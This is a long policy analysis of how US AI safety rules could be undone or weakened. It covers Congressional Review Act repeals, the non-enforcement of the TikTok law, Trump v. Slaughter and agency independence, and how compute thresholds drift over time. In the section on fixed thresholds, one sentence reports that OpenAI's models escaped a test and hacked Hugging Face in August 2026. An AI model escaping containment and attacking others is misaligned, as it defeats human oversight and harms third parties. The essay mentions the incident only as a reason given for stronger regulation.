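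Congress can also use the act to reject the withdrawal of a rule, if the withdrawal is itself a rule. In 2021 it repealed Trump's methane rule, which restored stricter limits from the Obama years. An index of the *Congressional Record* on GovInfo lists dozens of such attempts in 2026. Most opposed the consumer bureau's withdrawals of guidance, and one opposed a one-year suspension of export limits on affiliates of blacklisted companies. Thirty senators can force a vote on such a resolution, but it needs a majority to pass and the president's signature to become law. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto their resolutions, as Biden did 11 times.

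### An AI safety rule issued in 2028

Suppose that on 15 September 2028 an agency with the necessary statutory power issues a major rule requiring developers to test their most capable AI models and report serious incidents.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2028 | The agency publishes the rule and sends it to Congress |
| Mid-November 2028 | The rule can take effect |
| 3 January 2029 | A new Congress meets, fewer than 60 Senate working days after the submission |
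| 20 January 2029 | The next president takes office |
| Late January or early February 2029 | The clocks restart on the 15th day that each house meets |
| About mid-May 2029 | The Senate's fast track closes |

Nobody will know the exact cutoff for 2028 until Congress adjourns. The Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* explains how to find it: count back 60 working days in each house from the final adjournment and take the earlier date. The cutoff fell in mid-June in 2016 and on 16 August in 2024, so a cautious agency would submit its rule by the spring of 2028. A rulemaking that took four years, the average the GAO found, would have had to start in 2024. A one-year rulemaking could start in the spring of 2027.

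If the new Congress and president repealed the rule, it would lapse immediately. The agency probably could not punish companies for earlier violations, because the law would treat the rule as never having taken effect. The agency also could not reissue the rule, or adopt one that was substantially the same, under any later president unless Congress passed a law specifically allowing it.

How much the agency could still do would depend on whether a court followed the majority or the dissent in the Sixth Circuit case. Under the majority's approach, the agency could probably issue a rule on incident reports alone, since the repealed rule also covered testing, but the dissent's approach would make even that risky. Moving the same requirements into guidance might not help, because guidance can also count as a rule under the Act.

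The repeal could also disappoint people who wanted stronger regulation. If Congress thought the 2028 rule was too weak, it could not use the Congressional Review Act to tighten it. It could only repeal the rule, and any replacement from the agency would have to be different enough to survive in court.

### The case for the act

Defenders see the act as a way for elected officials to control agencies. Congress delegates the power to write binding rules to unelected officials, and the review act gives Congress a realistic chance to object. Many older laws let one or both houses cancel an agency's decision without the president's approval, until the Supreme Court ended that practice in the 1983 ruling that also stopped reorganization plans. The 1996 act complies with that ruling because a repeal must pass both houses and go to the president like any other law. Two federal appeals courts have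 rejected claims that the act is unconstitutional.

The argument for fast repeal is strongest for rules that an outgoing administration finishes after losing an election. Ordinary repeal might take its successor years, which would let a defeated government keep setting policy. The EPA made a similar case when California sued over the 2025 repeals: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law."

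Revesz objects that the procedure allows little time for deliberation and no amendments, and that the wider reading unsettles decisions that companies and states have relied on for years. Supporters of the 2025 votes can answer that the Senate has always had the final say over its own procedures. But a deadline does little to protect a settled policy if a majority can restart the review period.

The ban on similar rules is the hardest part to defend on democratic grounds. A repeal needs a simple majority in the Senate, but a law lifting the ban would normally need 60 votes. Voters could later elect a president and a Congress that favor the rule and still not get it back, as supporters of the broadband rules have found since 2017.

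## The TikTok law and the privacy oversight board: statutes not carried out

The Congressional Review Act does not speed up the repeal of statutes, so a president who dislikes one may find it easier to leave it in place and not carry it out. Trump did this with two statutes in the first days of his second term. He told the Justice Department not to enforce a 2024 law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. He also dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, leaving it with too few members to act.

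### The law requiring TikTok's sale

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is a Chinese company, and American officials feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. In 2020 Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. Courts blocked a related ban, Biden withdrew it in 2021, and ByteDance kept the app. Congress then passed a statute, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, as part of a foreign aid package in April 2024. The House passed the part containing it by 360 to 58, and the Senate passed the whole package by 79 to 18.

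The act gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. After that, app stores could not legally offer or update the app, and other companies could not host it. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of about $850 billion for TikTok's 170 million American users. The president could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, but had to certify to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place.

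The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down for several hours around the deadline and came back after Trump promised to act (Fortune, 2026). He signed the first of five orders on the day he took office.

| Order signed | Enforcement paused until | State of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 | No buyer |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 | Talks stalled after new US tariffs on China |
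| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 | Still no agreement |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Outline agreement with China |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 | Trump approved the outline |

The TikTok law allowed the president a single 90-day extension, but Trump never made the certification it required. His pauses in enforcement lasted about a year, four times as long as the law allowed. *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, overlooks the extension and says the law had no mechanism for presidential delay.

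### The Justice Department's promises to companies

Even after the first order, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, when they had letters from the attorney general, Pam Bondi. The Justice Department later released the letters it had sent to ten companies, in response to a public records request. Bondi told the companies that they had not broken the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. She argued that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs.

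The promises went further than an ordinary decision not to prosecute, which a new attorney general can reverse. The government usually has five years to seek civil penalties, so a later administration could otherwise have sued over what the companies did in 2025. Bondi tried to rule this out in her letters. No court has decided whether an attorney general can give up such claims, but a company that had relied on a written promise would have a strong argument that punishing it was unfair.

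Hardly anyone could challenge the pauses. Only the attorney general could seek penalties under the act. To sue in federal court, a person must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the lawsuit could remedy. A TikTok user's worry about Chinese influence is unlikely to count, because it is a general concern that millions of people share. Members of Congress generally cannot sue because the executive has ignored a law they voted for. The Supreme Court has also presumed since 1985 that judges cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. In 2023 it ruled that two states lacked standing to challenge the federal government's priorities for arresting immigrants.

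A rival such as Meta could perhaps have shown that it lost users and advertising to TikTok. But suing would have meant challenging a president who was openly protecting the app, and the case would also have threatened Apple and Google, whose stores distribute Meta's own apps.

### How the TikTok dispute ended

Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that the White House and China's government agreed in September 2025 on the outline of a sale. The fifth order, the White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security*, declared that the sale would count as a "qualified divestiture" under the act once the parties signed the agreements. TikTok announced the new American company on 22 January 2026, a day before the last pause ended.

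Three managing investors, Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, each hold 15% of the new company, according to the retail trade publication Chain Store Age. ByteDance kept just under 20%, the level at which the act treats a company as foreign-controlled. The act also barred a sold app from cooperating with its former owner on its video recommendation algorithm, yet the new company licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American data. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Ignoring the TikTok divestment law remains Trump’s biggest abuse of power* argues that this was not the clean break Congress required. Sherman (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, concluded that the deal let Trump keep a campaign promise to save an app that more than a third of American adults use.

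The statute had some effect even though the government never enforced it. Trump's 2020 order had produced no sale, whereas ByteDance gave up most of its American business under the 2024 law. A likely reason is that a later president could have enforced the statute at any time, and only Congress could remove that threat. But the sale came a year late, on terms that the president judged sufficient and that few people had standing to dispute.

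### A privacy board without a quorum

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. It first placed the board inside the White House, then made it an independent agency in 2007. The board has five seats, and no more than three members may come from one party. The president nominates members to six-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. The board needs a quorum of three members to act.

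On 21 January 2025 a White House personnel official emailed two Democratic members of the privacy oversight board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They refused and the White House dismissed them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The chair, a third Democrat, was already about to leave, so the dismissals left one Republican on the board.

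Without a quorum, the board could not open new projects or close existing ones. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the staff could continue work the board had already approved, as they had during an earlier shortage of members. So they could keep drafting a report on a surveillance program, but the board could not finish it and present it as its own. EPIC (2025), a privacy advocacy group, joined more than 26 other organizations in asking Congress to defend the board's independence.

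LeBlanc and Felten sued, but the board's statute does not state when a president may dismiss a member. The two members argued that Congress gave them fixed, staggered terms and deleted earlier wording under which they served at the president's "pleasure" (MLex, *PCLOB members tell US appeals court Congress insulated board from presidential control*, 2025). The Justice Department replied that the statute contained no clear protection against removal, and that Congress was unlikely to have created one when it rewrote the law in 2007 (MLex, *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal*, 2025).

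On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ordered the government to reinstate the members. In July a three-judge appeals panel suspended that order while the government appealed. In October the appeals court postponed the case until the Supreme Court had decided a related one about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In November 2026, almost two years after the dismissals, James (2026) was still urging the court to rule for the members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

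### Trump v. Slaughter

In the FTC case, the statute did state when a president could dismiss a member. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his administration's priorities.

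In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that this limit on dismissal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss the people who exercise it. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States, and the majority considered all three executive work. The Court also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal.

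The three dissenting justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, pointed to the dozens of agencies Congress had built on this model and argued that Congress had created them because it expected them to be independent. Roberts answered that the practice being common did not make it constitutional.

The ruling does not decide the fate of every protected office.

| Type of body or official | Position after the ruling |
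|---|---|
| Commissions that make binding rules, decide cases or bring government lawsuits | The president may dismiss members at will |
| Federal Reserve | Undecided, because it may follow an older tradition of independent national banks |
| Specialized courts, such as the Tax Court | Undecided |
| Bodies without executive power, such as those that only investigate and inform Congress | Congress may be able to protect members |
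| Officials whom a department head appoints | Not at issue, although older rulings let Congress limit some dismissals |

On the same day, the Court ruled in favor of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss for cause. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had not given Cook a chance to answer the accusations.

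The Court usually strikes out an invalid limit on dismissal and keeps the rest of the statute, so commissions like the FTC keep their powers and come under the president's control. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power to these agencies if it had known the president would control them. An AI law that gave broad rulemaking power to a new commission would raise the same concern. Each new president could replace the commissioners and rewrite the rules, though the changes would have to go through public comment, as they do at other agencies.

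The decision also weakens some of the protections that Lewis linked to longer agency lives. Many statutes still provide for fixed terms and seats reserved for the other party, but a president can now dismiss the members and leave their seats empty. Lewis's estimates come from a period when presidents rarely did this, so they may overstate how much these features help agencies last today.

Members of at least eight independent agencies had sued over their dismissals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear two of these cases, leaving in place rulings that allowed the dismissals. A former member of the National Labor Relations Board brought one of the two cases, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s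 takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) describes an appeals court considering dismissals at two lesser-known boards in November.

It is still uncertain whether Congress can protect the privacy board's members from dismissal. The board advises and reports but does not regulate anyone, so it is closer to the bodies that Congress may be able to protect. However, it is part of the executive branch and advises the president as well as Congress. An AI incident board like the one Senator Markey has proposed would have a similar problem. It would have the best chance of keeping independent members if it only investigated accidents and reported to Congress, and a much weaker chance if it could fine companies. CAISI's case is different because the commerce secretary appoints its director. Congress could still try to limit the secretary's power to dismiss the director, but the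 broad wording of *Slaughter* makes that limit easier to attack.

### The case for executive discretion

No government can enforce every law against everyone who breaks it, so officials have to decide which cases matter most. Presidents of both parties have gone further and left some laws unenforced against whole groups. In 2013 the Obama administration postponed penalties for employers who did not offer health insurance, and the Justice Department has long left most marijuana businesses alone in states that permit them. In *Slaughter* the majority treated decisions about whether to sue as central to executive power.

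Trump's supporters can argue that strict enforcement in January 2025 would have cut off millions of users without producing a sale. Congress wanted a new owner, and pausing enforcement gave the administration time to find one. A president is also well placed to weigh the dispute against the rest of the country's relations with China.

On dismissals, the majority argued that voters need to know whom to blame when power is used badly. Commissioners whom nobody can remove may also block policies that voters have just chosen. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, was a conservative whom Franklin Roosevelt did not want at the FTC during the New Deal. The argument also applies to AI, because a new administration may have good reasons to change course as the technology develops, and commissioners with seven-year terms could prevent it.

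But the president's control over officials does not include the power to set aside the law they are supposed to carry out. In 1838 the Supreme Court rejected the idea that the president's duty to execute the laws lets him forbid their execution. Choosing which cases to pursue is different from suspending an entire statute that Congress had passed months earlier and the Court had just upheld. The TikTok act also contained its own procedure for delay, which Trump did not use. The strongest argument for the first pause was that the new administration needed time, but that argument is much weaker for the fifth.

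### Drafting against a refusal to enforce

When only the attorney general can enforce a law, one official can suspend it. Congress can reduce this risk by letting people harmed by a violation sue. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, for example, lets people who receive certain illegal calls claim $500 for each one. The main weakness is standing. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue in federal court over a violation that caused them no concrete harm, even when Congress has given them the right to. A developer that skips a required safety test may harm nobody until there is an accident. Companies also strongly oppose private suits, partly because lawyers can bring large numbers of weak claims.

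Congress can also authorize state attorneys general to sue, as it did in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. But a state cannot sue a company under that act while a federal case against the same company over the same violation is pending, so a hostile administration could block the states by filing a weak case. An AI safety statute could omit this restriction, at the risk of conflicting lawsuits. States would also need expertise in advanced AI that few of them have.

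Congress could also forbid the attorney general to release companies from claims and give the government ten years, instead of five, to seek penalties. Companies would then have to consider what the next administration might do, as Apple and Google did for several weeks in 2025. A president might argue that the ban on releases interferes with executive power, and a court might still protect a company that had relied on an official promise.

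### Deadlines for slow rulemaking

An administration can also weaken a statute by never writing the rules needed to carry it out. The usual remedy is a deadline, but agencies can easily miss one that carries no consequence, as the White House budget office did with its guidance on AI. If someone with standing sues, a court can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but courts generally set a new schedule and leave the content to the agency. If the new deadline falls late in a president's term, the next Congress could overturn the rule under the Congressional Review Act.

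A stronger statute sets out what happens if the agency does nothing. In 1984 Congress banned land disposal of many hazardous wastes from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had written treatment standards by then. This gave companies a reason to want the standards, because a ban would be worse for them. An AI law could similarly apply basic testing requirements from a certain date until an agency replaced them.

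The fallback has to be workable, though, and Congress would have to write it years in advance for a technology that changes quickly. The agency could avoid the fallback by issuing a very weak rule, and Congress could postpone it, as European legislators did with the high-risk AI duties.

### Vacancies, quorums and acting officials

Setting a quorum is a difficult choice. The privacy board's three-member quorum prevents one person from issuing findings in the board's name, but it also let Trump stop the board's work by dismissing two people. The FTC counts its quorum from the members in office, so it kept working after Trump dismissed its Democrats, but only Republicans made the decisions.

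The Election Assistance Commission is a closer parallel to a body for AI standards, because it adopts voluntary guidelines for voting machines and runs a program for testing them. It needs three of its four members to approve an action. Trump had removed all the commissioners by 10 July 2026, less than two weeks after *Slaughter* (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that career staff could continue daily operations but that the vacancies could affect decisions on voting technology and standards.

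Congress could let a body's staff carry on defined tasks without a quorum, such as testing products under existing standards and publishing the results. Removing the body's members would then disrupt its daily work less. But staff could not change the standards, which would become outdated if the body lacked a quorum for long. Congress could also let members serve past the end of their terms until successors arrive, although a president who can dismiss members at will could dismiss them too.

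The Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which sets the 210-day limit on acting officials, generally does not let a president fill seats on independent commissions with acting members. For an office with a single head, Congress can name the deputy as the automatic replacement, as it did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees banks and lenders. When the bureau's director left in 2017, Trump used the general vacancies law to appoint his budget director instead, and a federal judge refused to stop him. To prevent this, a drafter would need to state that only the deputy may temporarily fill the vacancy. Even then, a president could dismiss the deputy, and no statute can force a president to nominate someone or the Senate to confirm them.

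### Staff cuts

The same bureau is now the subject of a case about whether layoffs can disable an agency that Congress created. The Trump administration tried to dismiss most of its staff in 2025, and the employees' union sued. Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026) reports that 11 appeals judges heard the case in February 2026. In June the court declined to let the administration immediately lay off about half of the remaining staff and sent the plan to a lower court for review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

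The bureau's statute helped the union because it lists specific tasks, including collecting consumer complaints through a website and a toll-free number. A judge can ask whether the remaining staff can do them. CISA still exists in law but has lost a third of its workforce, and it is harder to prove that an agency with a broad mission has become too small to carry it out. A duty to evaluate certain models each year and publish the results would protect an AI testing center better than a general instruction to promote safety. But staff must keep performing specific duties even after they stop being useful.

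Congress can also set a minimum number of employees, which is simpler for a court to check. But an administration can meet the minimum with inexperienced staff, and Congress must fund the positions each year and prevent the president from withholding the money. Dismissed employees may have to take their complaints to the Merit Systems Protection Board before they can go to court. That board has the same weakness as the others. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal from a member whom Trump had removed despite statutory protection against dismissal, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision* reports. Experienced testers may also have found other jobs before a court orders the government to take them back.

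## Technical thresholds in statute, from 1997 computer export limits to AI training compute

A statute can lose its effect even while officials enforce it, if technology overtakes the threshold that determines what the law covers. Most laws on advanced AI cover a model only if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeds a set amount. Congress wrote a similar limit on computer exports into law in 1997, and a desktop computer exceeded it in less than two years.

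### The 1997 limit on computer exports

In the 1990s the government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the speeds at which exporters needed a license and sorted countries into four tiers, as GAO (1998) describes. Civilian buyers in tier 3, which included Russia and China, could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license. Reports then emerged that both countries had obtained American supercomputers for military research, some of it at nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress tightened the controls in the defense act for fiscal year 1998. Clinton signed it in November 1997 after twice threatening a veto, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*.

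The act required a company to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country (Commerce rule, Federal Register, 1998). If any of five agencies objected in writing, the company needed a license. The department also had to check on machines after delivery. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 proposed exports under the notice procedure. Commerce reported that its 104 completed checks had found nothing wrong, but an unfinished check suggested that two computers may have been diverted to a military user. Another 286 exports still awaited a check, nearly two-thirds of them to China.

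The law therefore produced some scrutiny, but its performance limit soon became outdated. In August 1999 Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer fast enough to exceed the limit, and advertised it as a supercomputer. Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* explained to Congress that buyers could also link ordinary workstations and personal computers into a cluster that performed like one fast machine.

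Congress expected the limit to need changing, so the act, as published on govinfo, set it at 2,000 MTOPS or any other level the president later established. Before changing it, the president had to send Congress a report on the military uses of computers at the new speed and wait 180 days. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000. According to CounselStack's copy of the law, the waiting period excluded days after a Congress had adjourned for good. Congress could block a change only by passing a new law, and it never did.

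The speed at which a license became compulsory was a separate number in Commerce's regulations, which the president could raise without waiting.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| November 1997 | Congress requires notice above 2,000 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | Clinton raises the license level to 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | Clinton raises the license level to 85,000 MTOPS |
| March 2001 | Commerce stops requiring notices |
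| January 2002 | George W. Bush raises the license level to 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | The government replaces MTOPS with a new measure, weighted teraflops |

The notices ended because the notice level had reached the license level, leaving no computers in between. The Commerce Department's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the end date as 20 March 2001. The procedure had lasted a little over three years, and Congress never repealed it.

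Congress's review of the changes was weak. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* found that the president's July 1999 report did not fully meet the act's requirements. *Export Controls* (2002) found that the next administration had not adequately justified its increase, and *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found gaps. The increases took effect anyway, because the act attached no consequence to a poor report. GAO had also urged the agencies to consider other ways of protecting national security, but its record of recommendations shows that they studied only a few alternatives to the speed measure.

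Still, leaving the limit unchanged would have been worse. By 2002 it would have required the government to review exports of ordinary office computers, while doing little to stop a foreign weapons laboratory from linking cheap ones together. Computer makers had a strong commercial reason to press for higher limits, so the limit did not stay out of date for long.

### Thresholds in AI law

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order lasted less than 15 months, but lawmakers in California and New York copied the threshold.

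| Instrument | Threshold | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Commerce secretary | A departmental decision, after consulting four other officials |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | State legislature | A new statute, with yearly advice from a state agency |
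| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | A new statute |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in yearly revenue, with extra duties above $500 million | Congress | A new statute |

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department the most freedom. The 10²⁶ figure applied only until the commerce secretary set other conditions, which the secretary was supposed to update regularly. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must adjust the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. It does so through a delegated act, which can amend certain details of a law. A change takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period either can extend by another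 three.

California left it to the legislature to decide whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must make a recommendation each year, but lawmakers can ignore it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still faces as it implements SB 53. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

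The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a federal draft, sets its numerical thresholds in its definitions, which give no official the power to change them. Developers above the lower revenue threshold would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the government of serious incidents within 15 days. Those above $500 million would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A bill to codify CAISI from Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's two sponsors, instead lets the center define a frontier model. The difference makes sense because companies facing penalties have a stronger claim to know in advance what the law covers. The draft carries fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, while the CAISI bill uses its definition mainly for voluntary testing.

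Revenue thresholds protect small companies from paperwork designed for large ones, and officials can check them from a company's accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Under the federal draft, a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations and have no obligations. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed avoided this problem by using the cost of the computing, set at $100 million, instead of revenue. But computing gets cheaper, so the amount of computing needed to reach a cost threshold also changes over time.

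### How fast a compute threshold drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. To estimate how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale for 179 models. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute like this:

C = k log F + b

C is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b captures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A year of better algorithms and data therefore raised capability as much as multiplying training compute by exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

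If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations in t years. The sixfold estimate is very uncertain, as results for the three Llama families ranged from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the yearly gain at two to six times.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | After one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
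|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even the slowest rate in the table matters for a law meant to last. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in December 2026 if efficiency doubled each year, and about 4 × 10²³ if it improved sixfold a year.

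The sixfold rate may not apply at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the adoption of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more as developers use more compute, so much of the measured progress may have come from larger compute budgets rather than steady new ideas. If so, a small developer gains less each year than the average suggests, and the drift would slow if budgets stopped growing. Ho and colleagues also warn that the rate may depend on scale, but they lacked the data to test this.

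The *International AI Safety Report* said in February 2026 that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic was therefore building some of the world's best models below the threshold within about a year of developers reaching it.

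This is consistent with the sixfold estimate, under which matching a 10²⁶-operation model from early 2025 would take only 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2026, leaving plenty of room to build a better model below the threshold. It is also consistent with a twofold rate. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so its statement confirms that the compute needed for a given capability is falling, but not how fast.

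The word "most" in the disclosure also leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that the disclosure undermined plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10²⁶. In that case Anthropic would remain a frontier developer under SB 53, but the law's reporting duties for individual models would not apply to most of what it released in 2026. SB 53 also counts the later stages of training, but an Anthropic co-founder confirmed that the company's figure already includes them.

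A compute threshold can also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. A threshold between the two amounts would have covered only GPT-4.5.

Fixed thresholds also have the opposite problem of gradually covering more companies. Anthropic's draft federal bill, leaked in October 2026, would set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a startup would go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations in about 17 months, and by then a model of that size might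 be unremarkable.

The 1997 computer export limit erred only by covering more and more harmless computers, and manufacturers complained until presidents raised it. AI compute thresholds can also miss capable models, but no company has a reason to complain about that, because being exempt saves it work. Startups whose models exceed a threshold will complain, so political pressure will probably push thresholds up even when the risks are a reason to lower them.

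### Fixed numbers or delegation

A numerical threshold in a statute makes it clear which models the law regulates. Developers can estimate their compute before training begins to find out whether the law will cover them, and judges can apply the threshold without deciding what makes a model dangerous. An agency that dislikes the law cannot quietly raise the threshold, because only the legislature can change it, in a public vote.

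But the legislature may never update the threshold. Lowering a threshold in federal law would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, against opposition from the companies it would newly cover. A serious incident can shift the politics. In August 2026, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Waiting for accidents is still a poor way to update a threshold. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which early rules risk locking in ineffective policies and late ones leave the public exposed. A fixed threshold can cause both problems at different times.

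Letting an agency set the threshold allows faster changes, but a hostile administration could use a full rulemaking to raise it until it covers nobody. The administration could also do nothing while efficiency gains bring more models below the threshold. Courts seldom force an agency to revise a rule unless the statute sets a specific deadline, so inaction is the legally safer way to weaken the law. An agency that supports the law would have to lower the threshold early enough in a president's term that the next Congress could not repeal the change under the Congressional Review Act.

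For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress regulated "advanced AI models" without defining the term and an agency set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a court could now decide that the agency had misread the law, even if the number was reasonable.

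*Loper Bright* makes vague delegation riskier but affects explicit delegation much less. The Court said that a statute may expressly give an agency discretion to define a term or fill in details, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. A clause allowing the commerce secretary to change the compute threshold by rule, within stated limits and for stated reasons, should therefore be fairly safe. The ruling applies to federal agencies, so it does not govern how state courts review a California or New York regulator, or how European courts review the Commission.

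### Designs that combine the two

One compromise is a default number with a scheduled review. SB 53's yearly recommendations are a mild version. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the number will already be six times too high at each annual review, and 36 times too high if the legislature takes another year to act. The EU's procedure is stronger because the Commission's change takes effect unless someone blocks it. The history of the 1997 limit suggests a further safeguard, requiring an independent body such as the GAO to confirm that the official report meets the law's requirements before a change takes effect.

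Congress could instead write the change into the statute, for example by halving the threshold every year. This would require no further decisions, but it would commit Congress to a guess about how fast training efficiency will improve. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. That would be about 27 times too high if efficiency had improved sixfold each year, and too low if it had hardly improved at all.

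Using several criteria makes a law less dependent on any single number, but the effect depends on how the law combines them. The federal draft requires a developer to exceed both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so a model that falls below 10²⁶ operations is not covered, however large its developer is. In the EU, compute is only one route to coverage. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using factors such as its test results and its number of business users, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model should not be covered. This approach works much better when a compute threshold becomes outdated, but it relies on officials who are willing to use their judgment and able to defend it in court.

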